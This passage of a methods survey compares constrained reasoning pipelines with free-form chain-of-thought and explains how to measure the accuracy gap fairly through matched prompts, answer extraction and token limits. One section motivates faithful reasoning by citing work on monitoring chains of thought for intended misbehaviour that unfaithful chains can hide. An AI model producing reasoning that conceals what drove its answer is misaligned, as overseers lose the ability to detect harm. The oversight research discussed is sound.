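# Measuring the accuracy gap between constrained and free-form reasoning in language models

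## What is being compared, and what the accuracy gap means

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually answers multi-step questions more accurately if it first writes out intermediate steps, commonly called chain-of-thought. This is free-form reasoning because the model writes the steps in ordinary prose, with no required structure. A constrained pipeline forces the reasoning through a fixed structure, such as a program, a set of isolated subquestions or an output grammar.

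People build constrained pipelines partly because other software needs output it can read, and partly because free-form reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the steps. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) reproduce an example from a set of school maths problems in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. John has 13 lego sets, sells some for 15 dollars each, buys 8 video games for 20 dollars each and has 5 dollars left. How many sets does he still have? The right answer is 2. In its chain, the model calculated the value of all 13 sets (195 dollars) and the cost of the games (160), added the leftover 5 to the 195 to get 200, and then gave the answer 0, which doesn't follow from any of those steps.

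Researchers disagree about whether a fixed structure lowers accuracy, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison.

### Three kinds of constraint

In a solver pipeline, the model translates the question into a program or a set of logical formulas, and conventional software runs the result. Suppose a car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. In Lyu and colleagues' system, the model writes one line of Python for the 3, one for the 2 and one that adds them, and a Python interpreter returns 5. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) does the same for logic puzzles. The model translates "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into blue_book > yellow_book, where each book's position is a number from 1 to 5, and a solver searches for an arrangement that fits. The translation stage is the model's step from the question to the program or formulas.

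A second design splits the question into subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) calls its version factored decomposition. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model first writes one subquestion about each band. It then answers each in a fresh context that contains only that subquestion (1996 and 2004), and a final call collects the answers and picks "yes". If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model fills in that answer and runs another round. The subquestions are answered separately so that a hint or bias in the original question cannot affect the date for Paramore unless the subquestion also contains it.

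The third kind holds the output to a grammar. For the car park, the grammar might demand a record in JSON, a common data format, with a "reasoning" field containing text and an "answer" field containing a number. Constrained decoding enforces this during generation: at each step, software blocks every token that would break the grammar and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

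p_constrained(next token | text so far) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × 1[token is valid],

where the last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other.

Of these, only the solver pipeline is faithful by construction, meaning that the steps fully determine the answer. The interpreter receives only the program, so if the second number in the program were 4, the answer would be 7. Factored decomposition comes close, but the last call also includes the original question, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still ignore subanswers at that point. The JSON grammar doesn't ensure that the answer follows from the reasoning, so it would accept a record whose reasoning field is "3 + 2 = 5" and whose answer field is 9.

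*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of constraint that a grammar can impose. Format constraints restrict layout, validity constraints rule out impossible answers, such as a word where an integer belongs, and reasoning constraints limit the steps themselves. Even under a reasoning constraint, the model still has to generate the answer after the steps, and that answer may not depend on them.

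The guarantee in a solver pipeline also has a limit, because it does not cover the translation of the question into a program. Lyu and colleagues state that this translation stage remains opaque. Another of their examples asks whether an apple would sink in water. The model writes a program that gives an apple a density of 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1, and the solver compares the two and returns "no". Readers can check the comparison but can't see how the model produced the 0.75. If the model had in some sense already arrived at "no", it could have supplied a density to match. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherent interpretability" is a claim until someone tests it, and this applies fully to the translation stage.

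### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg also supply the standard definitions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Correctness is a separate property, which is whether the answer, or a step, is true.

An answer can follow from a system's reasoning steps even when the steps or the answer are wrong. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, Lyu and colleagues' system correctly answered "true". The answer followed from its steps, but one of them falsely claimed that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a case where the answer itself is wrong. The premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. A human reader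 concludes that Harry gained knowledge. If the translation into formulas leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* a book, the solver returns "uncertain", which follows from the formulas but is wrong. Pan and colleagues write that reasoning in their system is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", which conflates whether the answer follows from the formulation with whether it is correct. A bad formulation can make the answer wrong, but the solver still computes the answer from it.

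Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows why the model made it. They also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because raters who cannot see inside the model can only judge whether an explanation is convincing. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check their system's reasoning, and correctly labelled the result plausibility. They relied on the system's design to make the reasoning faithful and, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out, did not explicitly measure whether it was.

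Researchers can only measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the model's decision process is not observable, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. These proxies may also measure different properties. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes temporal faithfulness (whether the model goes on writing after its answer is recoverable), logical faithfulness (whether the written premises entail the answer) and causal faithfulness (whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation). A solver ensures logical faithfulness, at least from the program onward, but does not establish causal faithfulness during translation into that program.

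Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's chain-of-thought for signs of intended misbehaviour is a useful safety layer, although the chains are incomplete records and some misbehaviour will slip through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes the safety of advanced systems as increasingly dependent on such oversight. If a chain can leave out what mattered, a design in which the answer cannot bypass the written steps looks attractive, but whether developers adopt it will depend heavily on how much accuracy it loses. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls a loss of performance relative to an unaligned baseline a performance tax, and argues that such taxes hold back adoption in competitive markets.

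Some developers already consider this kind of trade. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The swap gives up a little capability and uses more computing, but it makes the reasoning much easier to monitor, and OpenAI expects that such trades may become necessary as the stakes rise. There is disagreement, however, about whether the reasoning also has to be faithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that page, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that for most practical purposes an overseer needs a monitor that can accurately predict some specified property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm, and that this does not require faithfulness. If they are right, a constrained pipeline has to compete with free-form chains that are partly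 unfaithful but still informative enough, and even a small loss of accuracy needs a justification.

### The gap and the questions it can answer

The accuracy gap is a subtraction:

accuracy gap = accuracy of free-form reasoning − accuracy of the constrained pipeline,

in percentage points. A positive gap means the constraint costs accuracy, and a negative one means the constrained pipeline did better. Lee and colleagues define their "format tax" with the same sign, although their tables list the change from the free-form baseline, so that an entry of −5.8 there is a gap of +5.8. Relative figures are another trap. A pipeline that scores 60% against 50% for chain-of-thought has a relative gain of 20% and a gap of −10 points, and the headline gains that Lyu and colleagues report are relative.

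The subtraction is easy. The harder part is knowing what question the result answers, and there are at least three candidates.

The first quantity is how much accuracy a particular pipeline loses, with a given model and prompts, against a given baseline. Someone choosing between two finished systems needs this number, but it also reflects incidental details of the implementation. Lyu and colleagues examined questions from one benchmark that chain-of-thought got right and their system got wrong, and found that 29% of the errors were syntax errors in Datalog, a logic language that they suspect was rare in the model's training data. The gap on that benchmark therefore partly measures how well the model writes Datalog.

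Someone else may want to know how much the constraint itself lowers accuracy, with all else equal. With a grammar, the experimenter can test this by keeping the prompt and expected format fixed and switching token blocking on or off. Nguyen and colleagues did this and traced most of the apparent damage from constrained decoding to unequal prompts and output formats. With a solver pipeline, it is much less clear what to hold equal, because a model that must write Python needs different worked examples in its prompt from a model that writes prose. Lyu and colleagues kept the program but had the model state the answer instead of the interpreter, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by 50.8 points. This isolates the interpreter's contribution but doesn't show how the same model would have done had it reasoned in prose from the start.

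The remaining question is how much less accurate the best constrained system would be than the best free-form one. This is probably the question that matters most for long-term oversight policy, and it is the hardest to settle by experiment. Each measured accuracy is a lower bound on what that side could reach with more effort, so the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the gap between the best systems. The answer also changes as models and training change. Lee and colleagues found that a format requirement reduced accuracy little or not at all in most recent closed models, while open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) still lost accuracy. Training for both accuracy and faithfulness may not solve this. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that giving equal weight to correctness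 and faithfulness often left a model worse on both accuracy and the paper's measure of faithfulness than it was before training.

In an invented example, a team's solver pipeline scores 70% and its chain-of-thought baseline scores 76%, so the implementation is 6 points less accurate. The team notices that the pipeline's worked examples are worse than the baseline's and rewrites them to the same standard. With the prompts matched, the pipeline scores 74% and the gap is 2 points. The team then tunes each side as hard as it can, and the pipeline reaches 83% and free-form reasoning 82%, a gap of −1 point. All three measurements are sound, and a paper could report any of them as the effect of the constraint.

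### Two results from 2023

Lyu and colleagues reported that a method designed to be faithful by construction outperformed chain-of-thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks. In the same year, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that their most faithful method scored 81.8%, compared with 86.0% for chain-of-thought.

It is tempting to read these as two votes on one question. The studies had very little in common, however:

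| | Lyu and colleagues | Radhakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | program run by a solver | subquestions in separate contexts |
| Model | OpenAI's Codex, trained on code | a chat model with the same base as Claude 1.3 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 6 to 10, depending on the task | 14 |
| Model calls per answer | one, plus the solver | several |
| Choice among samples | none, or a majority vote over 40 | best of 5, as scored by a second model |
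| Tasks | maths, planning, multi-step questions, family relations | four sets of multiple-choice questions |
| Scoring | mostly exact match with a reference answer | choice of the right option |

The difference in tasks alone explains some of the disagreement. Both studies used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, and both found that constrained reasoning scored lower on it than free-form reasoning, by 9.5 points in Lyu and colleagues' main comparison and 4 points in Radhakrishnan and colleagues'. StrategyQA was the only one of Lyu and colleagues' ten benchmarks on which the solver pipeline scored lower. Five of the other nine were maths word problems, where an interpreter has an advantage because it makes no arithmetic errors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested no maths.

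The effects of prompts, compute, voting, tasks and scoring depend on one another, so estimating a separate allowance for each and adding them up would not bring the two results onto one scale. In Lyu and colleagues' data, with the same model and the same two methods, a majority vote over 40 samples cut the pipeline's lead on school maths from 9 points to 2 but widened its lead on family-relation puzzles from about 10 points to 26. An allowance for voting taken from either benchmark would therefore adjust the other in the wrong direction, and there is no reason to expect allowances for prompts or compute to transfer any better.

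## Giving both sides equally good prompts, examples and answer extraction

A dispute began in 2024 over whether a model reasons less accurately when it has to reply in JSON. This dispute is easier to analyze than the disagreement between the two 2023 studies, because the original researchers released their prompts and recorded outputs, and two critics reran the tests.

### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

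Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave several models the same questions and had them reply in ordinary text, JSON, XML or YAML. Three of the tasks required reasoning. GSM8K contains school maths word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of four names, so Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen give NRDN. In Shuffled Objects, it reads a series of swaps and works out who holds what at the end. For each task, the researchers wrote three descriptions of the task and three of the format, ran all nine combinations and averaged the scores.

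The reported losses were large. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 74.7% in text to 48.9% in JSON on GSM8K, and from 70.1% to 28.0% on Last Letter. It scored 7.6% on Last Letter in separate runs with "JSON mode", a setting that steers a model towards JSON without enforcing a particular layout. Format restrictions often helped with classification. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right diagnosis from a list 60.3% of the time in JSON and 41.6% in text. The researchers concluded that format restrictions significantly weaken reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more.

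Some of the paper's results fit that conclusion badly. On GSM8K, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku averaged 86.5% in text, 79.8% in XML and 23.4% in JSON. The difference in syntax seems unlikely to explain why accuracy fell by about 63 points in JSON but only about 7 in XML. The JSON scores also had a standard deviation of 22.8 points across the nine prompts, against 0.8 for text, so some wordings must have worked far better than others.

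Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation (its term for holding a model's output to a required structure). The company has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check his main complaint. On Last Letter, the text prompt specified the expected reply, including the words "The final answer is". The JSON-mode prompt, which he took from the released data, instructed the model to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema, which is the list of fields a reply must contain. This prompt fails the test Kurt suggests, which is whether a reasonably well-informed person could answer correctly from the prompt alone.

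The missing schema probably explains much of the 7.6%. It can't explain the 28.0%, because the prompts in those runs showed the required fields. Kurt wrote a new JSON prompt for his own runs. It included the schema, the model's proper chat format and a worked example with four names instead of the original two. Llama 3 8B then scored 0.77 on Last Letter with the structure enforced and 0.73 without. It scored 0.78 with and 0.77 without on GSM8K, and 0.44 with and 0.41 without on Shuffled Objects.

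His results table labels the lower figures "unstructured", but on GSM8K and Last Letter the model in those runs still saw examples in JSON and was asked to reply in JSON, though the software didn't enforce it. Comparing the unstructured 0.73 with 0.77 therefore shows only the effect of enforcement on a model already writing JSON, because 0.73 is not a score for free prose.

In comments on the Hugging Face page for *Let Me Speak Freely?*, the researchers replied that Kurt had also started from a weak text prompt. That prompt scored 57.33% on Last Letter with one worked example and 78.00% without it, while his best JSON run scored 77.00%. Text therefore trails JSON by about 20 points when the prompt includes one badly chosen example, and leads by 1 point, or one or two of the 150 test questions, when it doesn't. The researchers also revised the paper to add GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model,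 with OpenAI's own schema enforcement, and maintained that JSON was still worse when they averaged over prompts.

Castillo (2024), a developer who likes structured outputs and uses them daily, reran the tests independently in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. He thought it unfair to make the model write JSON in the unstructured condition, so he had it reason in prose and finish with a line starting "ANSWER:". He kept the two prompts otherwise as similar as he could. The results for Llama 3 8B changed little, and Kurt's conclusion held. He then tested GPT-4o-mini.

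The table gives the accuracy gap in points from each set of runs (positive where the constrained side did worse).

| Runs | Model | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, JSON on request, no examples | Llama 3 8B | +25.8 | +42.1 | +11.3 |
| Kurt, enforced against unenforced | Llama 3 8B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Castillo, enforced, three examples | Llama 3 8B | +0.5 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
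| Tam and colleagues, revision, enforced | GPT-4o-mini | +2.9 | −3.0 | +1.1 |
| Castillo, enforced, no examples | GPT-4o-mini | +0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Castillo, enforced, three examples | GPT-4o-mini | +0.9 | −1.3 | +26.8 |

When both formats had decent prompts, Llama 3 8B did about as well in JSON as in prose, so the losses originally reported for it disappeared. Without them, the claim that stricter formats hurt performance more loses most of its support.

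One result on one task still holds. GPT-4o-mini tracked shuffled objects less accurately in JSON than in prose, and Castillo could not close the gap by adjusting the prompts. The size of the loss depends on the examples. Adding three examples lowered the enforced JSON score from 89.8% to 65.9%, but the prose score only from 95.1% to 92.7%. Comparing the higher score on each side shows a loss of about 5 points with JSON at its best. The 27-point gap with the examples included mostly reflects how badly those three examples worked in JSON.

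Castillo admits flaws in his comparison. His answer parser was more lenient with prose, and he allowed up to three retries when a reply didn't parse. The retries mainly helped a function-calling variant that the table leaves out.

### Finding the answer in the reply

Software has to extract the answer from a reply before the reply can be scored. This is nearly automatic for a constrained pipeline, because the answer is in a named field or comes directly from an interpreter. In a free-form reply, the answer can appear anywhere and in any wording. A strict extraction script therefore tends to miss correct free-form answers while finding the constrained ones, which makes the constraint look better than it is.

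If the true accuracies are F for free-form reasoning and C for the constrained pipeline, and the reader misses a share m of the correct answers on each side, then

measured gap = F × (1 − m_F) − C × (1 − m_C).

Suppose both sides really score 80%, and the reader misses 10% of the correct prose answers and 1% of the correct constrained ones. The measured gap is 72.0 − 79.2, or −7.2 points, although the true gap is zero. (The formula ignores wrong answers that a reader accepts by mistake.)

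The error can be much bigger than that. Kurt scored one file of recorded Last Letter replies from the original study in three ways, without rerunning the model. A strict pattern that looked for "answer is" followed by four letters gave 0.35. The original study had used a second language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to pick out the answers, which gave 0.57. Kurt's own looser patterns, which also accepted answers such as "e-S-S-E" or "AAA R", gave 0.61. Compared with a hypothetical constrained pipeline that scored 60%, the same replies would give a gap of −25, −3 or +1 points.

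None of these readers is neutral. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed in this file, so they fit these replies unusually well. One of them accepts the letters after "Concatenating them is", which could be an intermediate result rather than the final answer. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku as their language-model reader, but they had checked it only against GPT-4 Turbo, whose readings showed 97.7% agreement with people's on 300 replies.

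They were right to reject strict matching, though. On GSM8K, extracting answers with a language model instead of a fixed pattern raised the measured accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 25.8% to 69.3%, but that of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B only from 82.5% to 86.0%. Strict matching would have ranked the models largely by how reliably they wrote one phrase.

Standard evaluation software had the same fault. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common tools scored GSM8K by taking the last number in the reply. Their prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box (a mathematical typesetting command), so a correct boxed answer got no credit if another number followed it. After they changed the script to read the box, prompts without examples, which had looked weak, beat prompts with examples on most recent models.

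The scoring method also causes some of what researchers call prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. The scoring compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options and ignored what it would have written. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. But a language-model judge isn't essential. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a parser that recognised equivalent algebraic expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

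Stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. In that study, human graders marked answers to 50 MATH questions under all twelve templates, and only 68% of the questions got the same verdict every time. Cheng and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors with no examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times.

### A prose prompt that asks for the same work

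Fair answer extraction doesn't correct for differences between the prompts' instructions. The fields in a typical JSON prompt require the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach and verify each step, while the chain-of-thought prompt it is compared with may be a single sentence. If accuracy is lower with the JSON prompt, the cause could be the format or the extra steps.

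Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated these with a third prompt. The plain chain-of-thought prompt had 82 characters, and the JSON prompt had 1,774. The added control was a detailed prose prompt of 1,280 characters that asked for the same analysis as the JSON fields but left the model free to write it as ordinary text. Fan calls this control information-matched. The test set, MATH-Hard, was 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, and the scores are averages over three runs:

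| Model | Plain chain-of-thought | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's score fell by 36.2 points. Fan attributes 8.0 of those points to the longer list of instructions and 28.2 to the format. The score of Sonnet, Anthropic's larger model, barely changed.

Haiku's 28.2 points need another look, because the model had a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Under JSON it hit that limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong. Under plain chain-of-thought it never hit the limit. Fan raised the limit for JSON and ran the problems again:

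| Haiku's prompt and token limit | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, 2,048 | 88.7 | 0% |
| JSON, 2,048 | 52.5 | 49% |
| JSON, 4,096 | 81.7 | 9% |
| JSON, 8,192 | 84.0 | 2% |

With room to finish, the loss shrank from 36.2 points to 4.7, so truncation caused about 87% of it. The extra instructions could account for all of the remaining 4.7 points, so the results don't establish Fan's interpretation that the format itself lowers accuracy. At the highest limit, JSON scored 84.0%, above the 80.7% that Haiku scored with detailed prose at the lower limit. Only JSON had the longer limit, so we don't know what detailed prose would have scored with the same room.

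GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence of a real loss in accuracy. None of its JSON replies hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%, still more than 15 points below its detailed prose score.

Fan's study reports no parsing failures, but that statistic can mislead because the study's software took the last number in a reply whenever it couldn't find the JSON answer field. A derivation that stops halfway nearly always contains a number, which the software would have returned as the answer. The reply would then have counted as a reasoning error rather than a parsing failure.

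The choice of schema mattered at least as much as the use of JSON. Fan also tried a light schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Haiku scored 90.3% with it, compared with 86.0% for chain-of-thought in the same batch and 55.3% for the full schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3%, 59.0% and 36.3% respectively. A team that had tested only the light schema would have reported little or no loss. The full schema may fairly represent what a real application demands, but it underestimates the accuracy that models can reach with JSON.

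The effect of JSON also varied with task difficulty. On GSM8K, where all four of Fan's models scored at least 90% with chain-of-thought, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on tracking shuffled objects and 19 on MMLU-Pro, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Haiku gained 2 points on MMLU-Pro overall, but it gained 15 on law and lost 13 on physics. Fan thinks JSON's separate fields suit checking legal options one by one, while physics needs a continuous derivation.

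Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning, so only a model with spare capacity can handle both. On the 77 MATH-Hard problems that both models solved with chain-of-thought, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665, which suggests that Sonnet does have more spare capacity. The explanation fits less well for the strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, which dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. That drop also conflicts with Fan's advice elsewhere that structured output is safe where a model scores above 90% without it, but it amounts to seven problems and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09).

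Sonnet scored 93% with the full schema in the original batch of the schema comparison, but 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Its scores in the other conditions were stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how the provider served the model, and keeps the original figure. That may be right, but nobody without access to the provider's servers can confirm it, so the finding that a strong model handles a heavy schema without losing accuracy depends on which batch one trusts.

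### Worked examples and tuning effort

Exemplars, the worked examples placed in a prompt, can bias the comparison towards one side by accident. A researcher building a solver pipeline tends to pick questions that translate easily into code. If the chain-of-thought baseline reuses those questions, its examples may leave out the ambiguous wording that prose could have handled. Converting a well-known set of prose examples into programs creates the opposite bias.

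Examples may teach the model how to solve the problem, or just how to lay out the answer. Kurt's reruns suggest that the second matters more than most people assume. When he replaced the two-name Last Letter example with a four-name one, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 under the strict reader, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 under the flexible reader. Most of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to write its answer in a form the strict reader could extract.

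Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the examples with "xxx". Keeping only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped, but removing that too returned the score to roughly its level without examples. Once answer extraction was corrected, examples did not help recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, though they did improve the reasoning of older or very small models, including Llama 2 7B.

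The standard chain-of-thought prompt of 2022, with about eight short worked solutions, is a doubtful baseline today. It was a sensible choice for Codex, the model that Lyu and colleagues used. But a recent model has already seen a great deal of step-by-step reasoning in training, and short examples may teach it to reason less. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of this in Ministral 8B, which seemed to copy the simplified solutions in its examples. Longer examples written by stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, did better than the 2022 ones but rarely beat using no examples. The experiments covered only mathematics, and the models tested were not trained to reason at length. The problem is probably worse for models that are, because their own reasoning differs more from a four-line example. If a constrained pipeline beats an eight-example prompt on such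 a model, the examples may have lowered the free-form score.

The constrained prompt can't just drop its examples, because a model may need them to learn an unfamiliar format. .txt's *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance* describes a test on GSM8K with Mistral 7B, a small open model. Rewriting the examples as JSON, without enforcing the format, raised the score by 17.5% over the baseline, and adding enforcement brought the total gain to 20.7%. In .txt's *prompt efficiency* experiment, scores with enforced structure barely changed with the number of examples, while the unstructured prompt did much worse with only one. A comparison using one example would therefore favor the constrained side. Giving both sides the same number of examples is easy to describe in a paper, but that number may not suit both.

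How much can unequal tuning be worth? Suppose the possible prompts for a task have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. The best of k prompts picked at random will beat the average prompt by about

1.16 × s for k = 5, and 1.54 × s for k = 10.

If s is 3 points, a team that tries ten prompts for its own method and one for the baseline gets an advantage of about 4.6 points even if the methods are equally good. This gain disappears on new questions if the differences between prompts are just noise from a small test set. If the differences are real, so is the gain, but the baseline could have had it too with the same number of prompts.

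The calculation also shows why averaging over prompts and comparing the best prompts can give different gaps. In the GSM8K results of Tam and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.6% in text and 49.3% in JSON, a gap of 27 points. The standard deviations across the nine prompts were 2.8 points in text and 12.0 in JSON. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, the best of nine prompts would score about 81% in text and 67% in JSON, a gap of about 14 points. The 27-point gap is the relevant one for someone who writes a single prompt, while the 14-point gap applies to someone who tests several and keeps the best.

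Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this spread still is. Hua and colleagues argue that modern models are more robust to wording than earlier work implied. But they studied paraphrases of ordinary questions, and models may be less robust when the prompt has to teach them a schema or a programming language. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) treats the prompt as part of the evaluation and cites earlier work that recommends reporting results across several plausible formats. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models across five templates and found that no family was consistently the least sensitive, so sensitivity needs to be checked whichever family is used.

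### A matching procedure

The following procedure would have caught most of the faults above. The specific numbers are reasonable starting points and have no special authority.

1. List everything that either prompt tells the model: the task, the permitted answers, the analysis to carry out and the layout of the reply. Put every item except the layout into both prompts. Then give each prompt to a colleague who hasn't seen the task and check that they could produce a reply that the software would mark correctly.

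2. Set aside about 200 questions for tuning and leave the test questions alone until the prompts are final.

3. Draw five sets of example questions at random from the training data, and discard none because it is awkward for one method. Write out each set in the natural style of each method, at the same length and difficulty as the test questions. Include a version with no examples on both sides.

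4. Allow each side the same number of attempts, for example ten prompts, each run on all the tuning questions. Changes to the schema count as attempts. Keep a record of the ones that failed.

5. Run three conditions on the test questions: the best free-form prompt, a detailed prose prompt that asks for the same analysis as the constrained prompt, and the constrained pipeline. The gap from the best free-form prompt is the cost to someone choosing between the two systems. The gap from the detailed prose prompt is closer to the cost of the constraint itself.

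6. Raise the token limit, equally for all three conditions, until fewer than 2% of replies hit it in any of them. Report that share for each condition, and never let the answer reader guess a final answer from an unfinished reply.

7. Write the answer reader using only the tuning replies, and apply the same rules for equivalent answers to every condition, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count alike. Have someone who doesn't know the reader's verdicts mark 100 test replies from each condition by hand. If the reader misses noticeably more correct answers in one condition than in another, fix it and score everything again.

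8. Alternate the conditions question by question, on the same version of the model and over the same days. Repeat part of the run a few weeks later if the model sits behind a provider's interface.

9. Report the gap for the prompts that did best on the tuning questions, together with the average and the range of the gap over the five example sets. If the sign changes from one set to another, say so next to the headline number.

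## Separating the constraint from the request for it

When a developer moves a model from prose to enforced JSON, two things change at once, even with matched prompts and a fair answer reader. The prompt starts to ask for JSON, and the software starts to block tokens. Fan's detailed prose prompt separated the requested analysis from the layout, but it didn't separate the request for JSON from the blocking. If the accuracy loss comes mostly from the request, better decoding software can't recover it. If it comes mostly from the blocking, a team could ask for JSON without blocking tokens and retry the replies that don't parse.

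### Switching each part on and off

A factorial design varies several factors in combination, so that each one's effect shows up with the others held still. Lee and colleagues treated the format requirement this way. Their prompt always described the task. They could add the grammar, two worked examples or both, and they ran each of these three prompts with token blocking on and off. The free-form baseline had only the task description. (They skipped enforcement with no mention of the format, because it produced incoherent text.)

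They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on six open-weight and four closed models. Three of the test sets had checkable answers: MATH-500 (competition maths), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles). The open models averaged:

| Condition | Replies in valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

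These figures cover all three prompts. With the fullest prompt, which included both the grammar and the examples, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.6.

Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of open model, test set and format. They found a statistically significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those, accuracy had already dropped before any masking. That count probably overstates the imbalance, because a test on 198 or 500 questions will usually miss an effect of one or two points. Richer prompts didn't close the gap. On MATH-500 in JSON, Qwen3 32B lost 6.4 points when the prompt included the grammar, 8.8 with examples and 5.3 with both.

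Enforcement can have large effects in either direction that the averages don't show. On MATH-500, requesting JSON lowered the six models' accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and adding the mask increased the loss to about 11 points, so masking accounted for about 4. A team that uses JSON for maths should therefore expect masking to lower accuracy by more than 1.6 points. When Nemotron 3 Nano was asked for LaTeX on the same problems, it lost 24.7 points without the mask and 4.2 with it.

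Among the four closed models, the request raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but lowered it by 5.2 for the older GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.4 nano's results also show why the request and the constraint need to be tested separately. Its MATH-500 score fell by 2.7 points when the prompt requested XML and by 59.4 when the software enforced it, because the model then often filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON caused no similar drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

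Other evidence points to a larger accuracy loss from enforcing a format than from requesting it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) kept the prompt fixed for three closed models and found that enforcement changed accuracy by only −0.7 to +3.3 points. With GPT-5.4, though, enforcement reduced the share of valid JSON from 86.9% to 80.8%. A working mask shouldn't do that unless replies are hitting the length limit, so a provider's enforcement setting may not be a plain mask.

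### Why a mask can't hurt once the reasoning is written

Nguyen and colleagues prove a result that explains why enforcement often costs so little. Hold the prompt and a finished reasoning trace fixed, so that the model has only the answer left to write. At each step, the mask divides every permitted token's probability by Z, the total probability that the unmasked model gives to permitted tokens at that step. If the grammar permits the correct answer, every token of it survives, and multiplying over its T tokens gives

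p_masked(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

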